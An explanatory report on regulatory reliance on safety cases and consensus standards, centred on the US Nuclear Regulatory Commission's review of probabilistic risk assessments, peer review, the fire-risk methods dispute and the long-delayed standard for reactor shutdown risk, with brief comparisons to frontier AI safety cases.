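# How regulators rely on safety cases when the technical standards behind them are unfinished

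## Safety cases, risk analyses and the standards they cite

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways among the industries where a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence to build or operate. Makers of automated vehicles write safety cases too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), had included safety cases in their plans for more capable models.

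A regulator seldom has the staff to repeat all the work behind a safety case or risk analysis. Often it accepts that work because the company followed a recognised method and someone competent checked that it did. This is regulatory reliance, and the recognised method usually comes from a technical standard. But standards are often published late or remain in trial use for years, and most of the standards for frontier AI do not exist yet.

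### Claim, argument, evidence

The consultancy Adelard developed a common notation for safety cases. Its *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false. For example, a library might claim that staff can safely use a stepladder to shelve books in the reading room. A reader can hardly assess "The ladder is safe" without knowing who will climb it, what they will carry, and on which floor.

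The evidence for a claim that a ladder is safe for staff to use might be the maker's load rating, last month's inspection sheet and a test of the rubber feet on the polished floor. The argument explains why this evidence supports the claim. A ladder can hurt someone by breaking, slipping or tipping over. The rating covers the heaviest member of staff carrying an armful of books, the test shows that the feet grip, and a house rule against leaning sideways is meant to prevent tipping. Writing the argument down makes it easy to see that none of the evidence shows whether staff obey the rule.

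Evidence in a safety case raises confidence but never amounts to proof. Buhl and colleagues add that the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and that the case has to be about an outcome. To make a safety case for a ladder that meets the national standard, the library still has to explain why meeting it makes the ladder safe in this room, because the standard may assume a level floor that the room does not have.

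Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not push companies to think about the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that direct evidence of this is scarce and some engineers think they give false assurance. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells inspectors that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, and that the operator also has to carry out what the case calls for.

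A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is narrower than a safety case and can serve as evidence within one. It lists the ways a plant can fail and estimates how often each would happen and with what result. For the ladder, somebody would count slips, tips and breakages per thousand climbs and record the resulting injuries. ONR's guidance for inspectors, *Safety cases*, calls for an analysis of faults, their likelihoods and their consequences, but also for much else, including staffing, training, maintenance, radioactive waste and eventual decommissioning.

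A PRA produces risk estimates, and someone must then argue that they are low enough. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative threshold for an AI system of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand or more people. Someone must also show that the model used in the PRA still matches the actual plant.

### How a committee makes a standard

A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee, usually outside government, agrees on under published voting rules. The committee is balanced, meaning that no single interest, such as manufacturers, can outvote the rest. A small group drafts the text and sends it to the full committee for a ballot. Members send comments with their votes, and the drafters answer the objections or change the text. The public also gets a period to comment.

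*Z136 Consensus Process* describes how the Laser Institute of America handles objections to the US laser-safety standards it runs. The institute sends unresolved negative votes and any substantive changes back to the committee, whose members may then change their votes. The committee can approve a standard over some members' objections. Those members can appeal, but at the national level they can argue only that somebody broke the procedure.

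At the national level, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that run such committees. ANSI (2023) describes its task as weighing evidence that these organisations followed its procedures. It approves the process and leaves the technical content to the committee, so a regulator that wants to rely on the content has to read it for itself.

Standards bodies revise their standards after publication, and regulators then review the changes. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society issued a joint probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) standard for reactors in February 2009, and in November 2017 they added an alternative set of requirements for earthquakes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the addition, with changes, in December 2020.

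Any of these steps can stall. Most people who draft standards do it on top of another job, and public funding only partly makes up for this. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a Q&A page on standards for the EU's AI Act, mentions a fellowship scheme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts, or about €8,000 each. Members may disagree about what the standard should cover, and because every substantive change goes back to the voters, resolving one disagreement can start another. The methods may be too new to standardize. The committee may also find that the document it planned to build on does not fit. European committees prefer to start from international standards, but the Commission judged that the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, had different goals and definitions from the AI Act, and it asked for a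 new standard on quality management. And if few companies would use a standard, few will send people to write it.

### What a law does with a standard

How much harm a late standard does depends on how the law refers to it.

A government can make a standard binding by citing it in a rule. US reactor rules do this with parts of ASME's Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. A plant that chooses the risk-based route to fire protection must also follow the 2001 edition of NFPA 805, a fire standard. That edition was still in force when the NRC revised its main guide on PRA in December 2020. If no standard exists, the agency must write the technical content itself or leave the subject out of its rules.

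Endorsement, which is less binding, is a regulator's statement that following a standard, with any listed exceptions, is an acceptable way to meet a requirement. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, endorses the 2009 PRA standard. Companies need not follow the guide, and NRC staff will accept another method if it gives them a sufficient basis for their findings.

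The listed exceptions can matter a great deal. One, in a table kept by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, concerns a sentence in the standard under which outside reviewers need not check every aspect of a PRA against every requirement. The NRC thought readers might take this as permission to skip some requirements. It clarified that reviewers must examine enough of the PRA to agree on each applicable requirement, and must also assess whether the assumptions are appropriate. Where the NRC has not endorsed a standard, the legal requirement still applies, so the company has to defend its own method and NRC staff have to study it in depth.

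A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that meet it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat them as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission reviews the finished text before citing it, so a published standard doesn't give this presumption automatically. If the standard is missing, the requirements still apply from the date the law sets, but a company can't rely on the presumption and has to show compliance another way.

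A duty can also depend on which standards exist on a given date. The NRC's 2020 guide summarises such a rule for companies with a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor. The company's PRA must cover the operating modes and initiating events (the faults or hazards that start an accident) for which NRC-endorsed consensus standards exist one year before the scheduled first loading of fuel. The company must upgrade the PRA every four years to take in newer endorsed standards. It may leave out subjects that have no endorsed standard until it applies to renew its licence. The PRA must then cover all modes and all initiating events, whether or not endorsed standards exist for them.

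The least demanding arrangement is disclosure, under which a company must publish which standards it used. A company that used none can report that and still comply. Buhl and colleagues discuss a similar arrangement, in which developers would have to submit safety cases to a regulator that could not penalise them or block a release. They see some value in it as an interim measure, since the regulator would learn to review safety cases before it had to rule on any.

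| Form of reference | What stays in force if the standard is missing |
|---|---|
| Binding rule | Nothing, until the agency writes the content itself |
| Endorsement | The requirement, which the company must meet by a method it defends |
| Presumption of conformity | The requirement, with the company showing compliance another way |
| Duty tied to a date | No duty on that subject for the time being |
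| Disclosure | The duty to report, even if the report is "none" |

### Three gaps that look alike

People say "there is no standard" about situations that call for quite different remedies.

Sometimes no suitable standard exists, either because nobody has published one on the subject or because the closest one was written for another purpose, as with ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Somebody then has to convene a committee and wait for it to write one.

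In other cases a standard exists but is provisional. A publisher may issue a standard or guide for trial use, so that it can be tested in practice before final approval. Either the standard or the regulator's endorsement of it can have this status. According to NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*, ASME and the American Nuclear Society issued a PRA standard in February 2021 for reactors that use something other than ordinary water as coolant, and the agency endorsed it in March 2022, but only through a trial guide. The trial period ended in May 2024. NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) explains that the agency reissued the guide with minimal changes in August 2026. Comments close on 19 October 2026, and a further three-year trial follows, which the agency may extend.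 The agency will then issue a draft, take another round of comments and publish a final guide. Applicants can use the trial guide in the meantime, but it contains no final staff positions and the agency may revise it.

The agency says that trying the guide on actual applications is the best way to settle the open technical questions. That is a fair reason, but it means the guide can improve only as fast as applications come in. Guide 1.200 also began on trial, in February 2004, and NRC staff tested it in five trial applications. By March 2009 it was in its second revision.

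In the remaining kind of gap, the standard is final and clear about what a company must show, but there is no agreed method for showing it. This was partly true of the 2009 PRA standard, which was written with operating reactors in mind. For a reactor that exists only as a design, some of its requirements do not apply and others cannot be met as written. For example, an analyst cannot walk through an unbuilt plant. The NRC had to issue separate guidance on how to meet the requirements.

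For frontier AI, the science behind safety cases is unfinished as well as the standards. AISI quotes a British defence standard that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and this wording can apply to AI. In 2024, however, AISI judged that the science was too young for anyone to build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. In its view, arguments that a model lacks the capability to do the harm were enough for the most severe risks at the time, but more capable models might need other arguments. A standards committee could quickly adopt a requirement to "show that the model will not evade human control", but this would help developers little until research establishes how to show it.

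### What reliance saves and what it leaves

Guide 1.200 mainly saves staff time. When a company uses it to support an application, NRC reviewers no longer need to examine the underlying PRA in depth. They base acceptance on a combination of the agency's position on what a PRA must contain, the consensus standard, and a peer review in which outside specialists compare the PRA with the standard. NRC staff also expected reviews to become more consistent, which benefits applicants as much as the agency.

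The regulator still has to exercise a good deal of judgement. Its staff examine the key assumptions and any peer reviewers' concerns that bear on the application. They may look more closely if the request is unusual, the company used a novel method, or parts of the guide do not fit the case. Before any of this, the agency has had to decide that the standard itself is sound, because ANSI does not judge that. Following a standard for doing a PRA also does not establish that the plant change a company wants to justify with the PRA is acceptable.

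A regulator can also assess safety cases without most of these arrangements. ONR's inspectors judge a safety case against the regulator's own published principles, most of which are not legal requirements. They sample the case in proportion to the risk instead of checking all of it, and they consider an unfamiliar approach on its merits if it achieves equivalent safety. This takes expert time. Buhl and colleagues point out that reviewing a safety case is bespoke and subjective, and takes the regulator a lot of work each time, whereas specific rules take a lot of work to write and keep up to date but little to check. A regulator that has relied on a standard must do this expert review when an application falls outside the standard, even if it has not hired the people to do it.

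## How the US nuclear regulator enforces the quality of a risk analysis

In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement encouraging the use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed. Reactor operators have since used PRAs mainly to support voluntary changes to their licences. For example, a licence might let an emergency diesel generator stay out of service for three days before the reactor must shut down. An operator that wants ten days for a major overhaul can use its PRA to argue that the extra time adds little risk. The NRC then has to decide whether the PRA is good enough to support that argument.

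Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200 (December 2020) describes one way to settle this for reactors cooled by ordinary water. It covers the "base PRA", the operator's standing model of the plant, which analysts use to produce the results for each request. NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* explains that a request for a longer diesel generator outage may need only part of the model, while a request to sort the plant's equipment by importance to safety may need all of it.

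### What the model has to contain

The NRC judges a base PRA by its scope, its technical elements, its level of detail and how closely it represents the plant.

The scope of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers the risks it measures, the plant operating states it considers, and the causes of accidents it includes. Operators of existing reactors usually report two numbers. Core damage frequency is how often, per year, analysts expect an accident that severely damages the reactor's fuel. Large early release frequency is how often, per year, they expect a large escape of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. The causes include equipment failures, human errors, floods and fires inside the plant, earthquakes, high winds, and external floods. Many PRAs leave some of these out. An operator with no earthquake model can narrow its request, take extra precautions,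 or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to estimate an upper limit on the earthquake risk. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance, an operator should quantify the risk from any cause it cannot show to be insignificant to the decision.

The technical elements are the analyses that make up a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). For the diesel generator, analysts would identify events that could start an accident, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the grid. They would work out how much equipment the plant needs to respond, and trace the sequences of failures that lead to core damage. They would also model how each system can fail, estimate failure rates from data, estimate how often operators make mistakes, and combine the results into a frequency of core damage. The NRC does not consider a PRA complete if any of these analyses is missing.

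A PRA must at least be detailed enough to reveal dependencies. Two pumps may look like independent backups until the model includes the one cooling-water line that serves both. How much more detail the PRA needs depends on the request.

The model must also represent the plant as the company built it and now runs it. Analysts walk through the plant to check that drawings and records match the equipment. If the company has changed the plant but not yet updated the PRA, it must justify using the old model, normally with a sensitivity study, which repeats the calculation with the new input to see whether the result changes.

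### Requirements and capability categories

An operator can use the 2009 PRA standard to show that its PRA has these properties. The standard covers a "Level 1" PRA, which models accidents up to core damage, plus enough of the next stage to estimate large early releases. It applies to reactors at power, and a separate standard for shutdown reactors is unfinished.

For each technical element, the standard has a few high-level requirements that state in general terms what the analysis must achieve. Each high-level requirement has supporting requirements, which set the minimum an analyst must do to meet it. Many supporting requirements come in three versions, called capability categories. The higher categories require more detail, more plant-specific data in place of generic data, and a more realistic model of how the plant would respond.

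Category II corresponds to current good practice, and NRC staff expect it to be enough for most applications. Category I may be enough for some requirements, while some applications need more than current good practice. For example, PRAs do not normally include pipe failures, but an operator that wants to change how it inspects its pipes needs a PRA that does. The same PRA can therefore be acceptable for one request and inadequate for another.

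The NRC reviewed the standard requirement by requirement before endorsing it. The staff had no objection to many of the requirements. They added clarifications where the wording was unclear and qualifications where they had a technical concern. Some clarifications look minor but make the standard stricter. For example, the staff changed "should" to "shall" in a passage on bringing in outside experts.

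One qualification concerns broken equipment that workers might repair in time to prevent core damage. The standard required analysts to collect data on such repairs from the plant's own experience or from applicable industry experience. NRC staff saw that an analyst could read this as permission to ignore the plant's own data, so they changed the text to have analysts use industry data when plant data are insufficient, which the staff thought likely for components such as pumps. The standard also did not require analysts to calculate anything from the repair data, so the staff added a requirement to estimate, for each accident sequence, the probability that the repair would come too late.

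### Peer review

The standard requires a peer review of the base PRA. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote the review procedure, NEI 17-07, and the NRC endorsed its second revision in the 2020 guide.

Besides checking the PRA against the standard, the reviewers check that analysts applied their methods correctly. They compare the model with the plant's design and procedures, and walk through the plant where its layout matters, as it does for fires and floods. They also check whether the results make sense compared with those of similar plants. Each reviewer should have performed the kind of analysis they are reviewing, not just reviewed it. Nobody should review work that they or their direct supervisor performed or supervised.

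Deciding whether a PRA meets a requirement takes judgement, because many requirements apply dozens of times in one model. Reviewers count a requirement as met if the analysts met it in most places and the exceptions are isolated mistakes. They count it as unmet if the failure is systematic, as in the guide's example of a PRA that never defines where one component ends and the next begins. In both cases, the operator has to correct the errors or show that they are irrelevant to its request.

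Reviewers record problems as findings. The standard does not require the operator to close findings before using the PRA. An operator that wants to close one can have an independent team confirm the correction under NEI's procedure. NRC staff then do not need to review the correction in depth, although they may observe the team or audit its report. If a finding stays open, the operator has to assess how it affects the particular request, justify its conclusion in writing, and make any necessary changes to the PRA first.

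### One requirement, from text to closure

Requirement QU-A3 is part of quantification, the step in which analysts calculate core damage frequency. In Category I, they need only a point estimate, which they get by using a single value for each failure probability. In Category II, they estimate the mean and account for what the standard calls the "state-of-knowledge" correlation. In Category III, they calculate the mean.

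Ignoring the correlation can understate the risk. Suppose core damage follows only if two identical valves both fail. Analysts think the probability *p* that such a valve fails when needed is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.0018, so its mean is 0.001. Squaring the mean gives a one-in-a-million chance that both valves fail. But the valves are of the same type and analysts use the same data for both, so whichever value is right for one valve is right for the other. The correct figure is the average of 0.0002² and 0.0018², or 1.64 in a million.

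The mean of *p*² equals the square of the mean plus the variance of *p*, so the simple calculation understates the risk more when analysts know less about a component. With three identical valves, the correct figure in this example is nearly three times the simple one.

NRC staff accepted QU-A3 with the clarification that analysts should account for the correlation across all event probabilities and do the calculation for large early releases as well as for core damage.

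Suppose a plant needs Category II for its diesel request, and a peer reviewer discovers that the analysts squared the mean. If they did so for one pair of valves but handled the correlation properly elsewhere, the reviewer may treat it as an isolated slip. If they ignored the correlation throughout, the PRA does not meet QU-A3 at Category II, and the reviewer writes a finding. To correct the model, the analysts run the calculation many times with different values of *p*, using the same value for both valves in each run. They then update the results and documentation, and an independent team checks the work and closes the finding. If the correction requires a new peer review, that review covers every applicable supporting requirement under the same high-level requirement, in case the analysts made related mistakes.

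The operator could instead apply with the finding still open. It would then have to use a sensitivity study to show that including the correlation does not change the accident sequences that matter for the diesel request.

### What NRC staff still examine

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can meet every requirement and still rest on a doubtful assumption. The standard leaves analysts some freedom in modeling, so two competent teams can make different assumptions and both comply. For some problems, such as how often people make mistakes under pressure, experts have not agreed on a single model.

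The operator therefore has to tell the NRC which assumptions are "key", meaning that they could change the result enough to influence the decision, and what the peer reviewers thought of them. If the longer diesel outage looks safe only when plant staff start a backup pump within twenty minutes, for example, the operator should show how the risk changes if they take longer. It may be able to skip such studies where an assumption follows a method that the NRC has already accepted for that kind of application.

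The application must also list relevant requirements that the PRA fails to meet, and those it meets only at a lower category than the request needs. The operator keeps the full documentation, which NRC staff can audit. The staff mostly receive a guide to the PRA's weak points, so the arrangement depends on the operator and the peer reviewers having found them.

### Where the legal force comes from

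Operators do not have to follow the guide, so the NRC enforces the quality of a risk analysis through regulations, licences and its power to refuse a request.

Nuclear plant operators normally have to give safety-related equipment special treatment, including extra testing, inspection and quality assurance. A regulation that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 2004, 10 CFR 50.69, lets them use a probabilistic risk assessment, along with traditional engineering judgement, to sort equipment by its importance to safety. Equipment of low importance can then receive lighter treatment, although it must still be able to do its job.

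The rule is voluntary, but an operator that chooses it must describe how it ensured that the "quality and level of detail" of its PRA and other analyses "are adequate for the categorization of SSCs" (the plant's structures, systems and components). It must also submit the results of the PRA's review. The guide, the standard and the peer review together give operators an accepted way to meet these requirements.

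When the NRC grants a request, it can add conditions to the licence. *Jan 25, 2017 Public Meeting With NEI on 10 CFR 50.69* (Miller, 2017) includes NEI's template for such applications. The template contains a proposed condition that the operator get NRC approval before changing its process for sorting equipment. Moving from a simpler earthquake analysis to a full earthquake PRA would count as such a change. A company officer must also sign the application under oath or affirmation.

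The NRC can refuse a weak application, send it back for missing information or work on better-prepared ones first. An operator that departs from the endorsed standard must show that its approach is equivalent, or that the difference does not change the important accident sequences. It also risks an in-depth review, which takes time and money. These pressures work because the operator wants something from the NRC. An older plant that never asks for a risk-based change has much less reason to bring its PRA up to the standard. Holders of combined licences for new reactors, however, are required by law to have a PRA.

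### The fire-risk dispute and newly developed methods

The standard lists what an analyst must do, but it seldom settles how. Fire protection showed how much trouble this can cause.

In July 2004 the NRC let operators follow NFPA 805, the 2001 fire standard, instead of older, more prescriptive rules. A committee of plant operators, NRC staff, insurers, equipment makers and other specialists had written the standard. Operators still needed a great deal of explanation. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Implementing a Risk-Informed, Performance-Based Fire Protection Program* (2018), a draft revision of its handbook, lists 36 formal questions whose answers had been incorporated since the first version. Some asked what ordinary words in the standard meant, such as "applicable" and "adequate clearance". The questions specific to fire PRA were numerous enough to need their own appendix.

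Several early questions were about how to count the things that might catch fire, such as electrical cabinets. The count can change the estimated risk. Suppose plants have averaged one cabinet fire each every twenty years. If an analyst counts 500 cabinets in a plant, that is one fire per cabinet every 10,000 years. If another analyst counts the same equipment as 1,000 cabinets, the fire rate per cabinet halves, and so does the estimated risk in a room where both analysts count ten cabinets. Both analysts may believe they have followed the standard.

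Operators also used new methods in their fire PRAs, but the 2009 standard neither defined newly developed methods nor set requirements for them, so peer reviewers had no criteria to apply. *Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3* (Gilbertson, Vasavada and Weerakkody, 2020), a briefing by NRC staff to the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, called this a "gap". The gap made reviews of NFPA 805 applications inefficient, and the staff lost confidence that peer review could judge new methods adequately. The briefing did not name the disputed methods or give the number of applications affected, so it is hard to tell how serious the errors were.

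The NRC first responded by adding conditions to licences. Some operators wanted to use their PRAs to calculate how long equipment could stay out of service, instead of following fixed limits. This use gives an operator the most flexibility and relies most heavily on the PRA of all those that Gilbertson and colleagues listed. The NRC let these operators proceed on the condition that they get its approval before adopting any PRA methods it had not already approved.

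A longer-term remedy was PWROG-19027, a report from the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an association of companies that run the most common type of US reactor. The report defines a newly developed method as one developed separately from current practice, or one that fundamentally changes an existing method, and sets 6 high-level and 21 supporting requirements for judging such methods. The NRC endorsed the relevant parts in its 2020 guide, together with NEI's procedure for applying them.

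A new method now goes through two reviews. In the first, specialists decide whether the method is sound. They examine the supporting information in detail, whereas reviewers of an ordinary PRA may work from samples. In the second, reviewers check whether a particular plant has applied the method correctly. An operator can use an ordinary PRA with open findings if it deals with their effects, but under NEI's procedure it may not use a new method in a PRA supporting a licence request until every finding on the method is closed. If the operator cannot close a finding, it can ask the NRC to review the method directly.

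### A 2009 edition in 2026

The 2020 guide endorses the 2009 edition of the standard, which was then nearly twelve years old. The NRC had first endorsed that edition about a month after it came out.

ASME and the American Nuclear Society published a substantially revised edition of their joint standard in May 2022. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024), this revision removed Capability Category III and added a section on newly developed methods. The next edition, published in March 2024, made minor corrections and expanded the text of two requirements on human error. NRC staff had already clarified one of these requirements, HR-G3, as it appeared in the 2009 edition.

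NRC staff told the advisory committee in November 2020 that they expected the next revision of the guide to endorse the next edition of the standard. In March 2025 they were still planning that revision and expected it to endorse the 2022 edition. The 2009 edition therefore still appears to be the endorsed one in October 2026, although the clearest NRC statement on this is a year and a half old. NRC's list *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in September 2026, includes new drafts of other guidance, on measures of overall plant risk and on the credibility of modelling.

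For operators, the delay mostly means extra paperwork. An operator can build its PRA to the 2024 edition, but a peer review that uses criteria other than the endorsed ones has to show that the two are consistent. Operators whose reviewers had used the 2005 edition similarly had to identify and address its differences from the 2009 edition, and NEI's template for 50.69 applications included 14 pages for comparing requirements under two earlier versions of the guide.

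The NRC acted on new methods despite the delay. It endorsed the owners' group requirements in December 2020, about seventeen months before the societies published an edition with a section on the subject. The drawback was that the NRC relied on a document that came from one industry group and had not been through a balanced committee.

### Is the review too close to the industry?

Critics can point to more than that document. The industry's trade association, NEI, wrote the peer-review procedure, and reactor owners' groups helped to develop the process and have carried out reviews for years. Of the 19 comments the NRC received on the draft of its 2020 guide, 15 came from NEI, three from the owners' group and one from an individual. Gilbertson and colleagues reported that the staff agreed operators should decide about closing findings by weighing the cost and benefit to themselves.

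The independence rule is also fairly narrow. It bars people from reviewing their own work or their supervisor's, but it does not exclude engineers from other operators. Those engineers may use similar methods at their own plants, and may expect to be reviewed soon by staff from the plant under review. A general ban on industry reviewers would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that reviewers have done these analyses themselves, since many people with that experience work for operators or their contractors.

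The NRC relies on several safeguards. It examined the standard and the review procedure before endorsing them. Reviewers must document their qualifications and findings so that others can trace their reasoning. The operator must disclose unresolved findings that bear on its request, and NRC staff can audit the rest. The staff also judge the key assumptions themselves.

The fire-risk dispute gives some support to both sides. Peer review failed to give the NRC confidence in new methods, and the agency restricted what operators could do without its approval. But it noticed the problem because its staff were still reviewing fire applications closely enough to find it. Rules on independence make reviewers less likely to defend their own mistakes, but they offer little protection against an assumption that most of the industry shares. The NRC needs enough specialists of its own to question such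 assumptions.

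## The US standard for reactor shutdown risk, authorised in 2003 and unfinished

A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps giving off heat. During a refuelling outage, workers open the cooling system, take pumps and generators out of service for maintenance, and may drain much of the water that would give them time to respond to an accident. The 2009 PRA standard applies only to reactors at power, so it does not cover these conditions.

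In *Proposed Staff Plan for Low Power and Shutdown Risk Analysis Research*, Travers (2000) told the commissioners who head the NRC that US and foreign studies consistently found that some shutdown conditions were a significant source of core damage risk. There had also been some close calls during shutdowns. In 1990, for example, the Vogtle plant in Georgia lost AC power and its normal shutdown cooling while the water level was low. NRC staff estimated that some shutdown events had carried a chance of core damage between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

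The American Nuclear Society had already started work on a low-power and shutdown (LPSD) standard and planned to issue the final version in June 2001. NRC staff proposed to help with it, write their own guidance, and improve the methods for analysing shutdown risk. Vietti-Cook (2000), in *Commission Voting Record*, reported that the commissioners approved the work on the society's standard and rejected the rest of the proposal. The NRC therefore depended largely on a committee it did not control. The society missed its June 2001 date, and the project did not receive formal authorisation until October 2003.

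### Four phases, with a deadline in 2008

By then the NRC was working on two rule changes that would let operators use PRAs more widely. One was 10 CFR 50.69, on sorting equipment by its importance to safety. The other would revise 10 CFR 50.46, the emergency cooling rule, and redefine the large pipe break that a plant must be able to withstand. In March 2003 the commissioners had decided that operators using the revised 50.46 would need a PRA covering every operating mode and both internal and external causes of accidents, once standards for such a PRA existed. The industry objected that nobody could produce such PRAs in time.

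In *Stabilizing the PRA Quality Expectations and Requirements* (Diaz, 2003), NRC chairman Nils Diaz instead proposed raising the requirements in stages. One of the other two commissioners sided with him, and *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2003) set out the plan they adopted on 18 December 2003.

Phase 1 was the existing practice, in which NRC staff judged a PRA only for the request it supported. For example, an operator seeking a longer diesel generator outage needed a PRA just good enough for that request. The Commission considered this practice adequate for the decisions at hand but inefficient, and planned to end it eventually.

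In Phase 2, each general type of request, such as changes to pipe inspections, would have its own standards or guidance. A PRA would have to meet the standards for that type of request and address every operating mode and cause of accident relevant to it. The operator could treat some of these qualitatively, in words or categories instead of frequencies, but should quantify any that could substantially change the decision. After a transition period, NRC staff could give applications that fell short a low priority or send them back.

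In Phase 3, a single PRA would support every use foreseen at the time, from planning maintenance to the revised 50.46. It would have to cover shutdown as well as power operation, and meet all applicable standards. The Commission told its staff to plan for Phase 3 by 31 December 2008.

Phase 4 had no date. In that phase, operators would quantify everything, with a full uncertainty analysis, and the NRC would review and approve more than 70 PRAs. The Commission wanted Phases 2 and 3 working before it spent money on Phase 4.

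The plan noted that there were no consensus standards yet for shutdown, earthquakes, flooding or fires. The two societies responsible for the standards told the NRC that the schedule seemed "rather ambitious", a warning quoted in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Draft Plan for Implementation of the Commission's Phased Approach to PRA Quality* (2004). The committee, which advises the NRC, recommended that staff be ready to write their own guidance if the standards were late. It also objected to the staff's proposal to give low priority to applications whose PRA covered subjects without existing guidance. An operator that had already modelled shutdown would have waited longer for an answer, even though the guidance writers would need to learn from such operators.

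In October 2004 the commissioners approved the staff's plan. According to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2004), once Phase 3 guidance was in place, the NRC would stop accepting Phase 1 applications but continue to accept Phase 2 ones. This made Phase 3 much less demanding, because an operator that met the standards for one type of request could build the all-purpose PRA for convenience but would never have to.

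### McGaffigan's dissent

The majority argued that a PRA need only be as good as the decision requires, so an operator changing one inspection schedule should not have to model every way the plant could fail in an outage. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield, who voted with Diaz, expected operators to provide better PRAs as they asked for more flexibility. The Commission saw no need for a rule requiring a particular level of quality because its staff could delay or return weak applications.

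Two members of the advisory committee had made a similar case in 2002, warning that demanding rigour regardless of need might drive applicants away. The committee as a whole disagreed. It thought that incomplete probabilistic risk assessments were undermining the credibility of risk-based regulation, and that this partly explained why such regulation was progressing slowly.

Commissioner Edward McGaffigan voted against the plan. He thought the NRC would require far too little of the industry in Phase 2, when it could demand the most, though he did not object to phases as such. Operators wanted the new rules because they expected large savings, which he believed would far exceed the cost of better PRAs. The NRC could make good PRAs a condition of using the rules. "The Commission will simply have no leverage once the 50.46 rulemaking is complete", he wrote in his comments on the Diaz proposal.

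McGaffigan based his argument on the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, which limits what the NRC can impose on plants that already have licences. The agency must normally show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the benefits would justify the cost. McGaffigan wrote that NRC staff had never convinced themselves that a requirement for PRA quality would pass this test. He thought they were wrong, partly because the safety benefits of a better PRA are hard to quantify before anyone has built it. But if staff did not change their minds, the NRC could obtain better PRAs only through voluntary rules, and he saw "no conceivable way" to carry out Phases 3 and 4 afterwards.

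He wanted operators using the revised 50.46 to have at least a Phase 3 PRA, reviewed and approved by NRC staff. He expected the rule to take three to five years to complete and put into effect, and thought that would be long enough. He complained that the commissioners had made both the March decision and this one behind closed doors, and predicted that they would soon have to reconsider.

### Four failed ballots and a long trial

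The low power and shutdown (LPSD) standard went to a formal ballot in 2005, 2008, 2009 and 2013, and failed each time. Wakefield (2018), the chairman of the group that wrote the standard, describes these years in *2018 Status of "Requirements for Low Power and Shutdown Probabilistic Risk Assessment"*. After the 2008 ballot, the group's members, all volunteers, answered more than 1,000 comments. The joint committee of the two societies approved the standard in 2014, for trial use only, and published it in March 2015.

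Wakefield took the number of comments as a sign that PRA specialists disagreed about what the standard should cover, and even about whether they needed one. The NRC did not require operators of existing reactors to use the standard, but it did want one. It had an employee in the writing group and helped pay for members' travel.

Shutdown risk is also difficult to analyze. A reactor at power stays in roughly the same condition for months, but during an outage it passes through many conditions, which analysts call plant operating states. The cooling system may be closed and full one day, open and partly drained a few days later, and then connected to a flooded pool while cranes move the fuel. Each state has its own water level, available equipment and time before the water boils, so analysts may have to model the same pump failure several times. They can merge states to keep the work practical,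 but merging too many may hide the dangerous ones. The group left fires inside the plant out of the standard because the changing states would have made the analysis too complex.

The group published the trial version with a list of questions for users, including whether the standard required too many operating states. By 2018 the group had received about 130 comments, from reactor owners' groups and from trials that included a proposed British reactor. Users reported that they had no accepted method for estimating how often workers' mistakes cause an accident during an outage, and little public data on which to base an estimate. Most equipment failure rates came from plants at power, and there was limited justification for using them in shutdown. There was also some disagreement about how to define core damage in a reactor that had been cooling for weeks. Solving these problems takes research,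 and the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, recommended studies on all three.

The writing group also had to keep up with the standard for reactors at power, from which it had borrowed many requirements. It based the trial version on the 2009 edition because later changes came too fast to follow. It then decided to wait until at least six months after the next at-power edition passed its ballot. In 2018 the committee expected to publish that edition in February 2019, but it came out in May 2022.

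| When the plan was made | What was due |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | Final standard in June 2001 |
| December 2003 | Phase 3, including shutdown, by the end of 2008 |
| March 2015 | End of the trial after three years |
| September 2018 | New ballot in early 2019, after an extension of the trial to December 2018 |
| End of 2025 | New ballot in 2026 |

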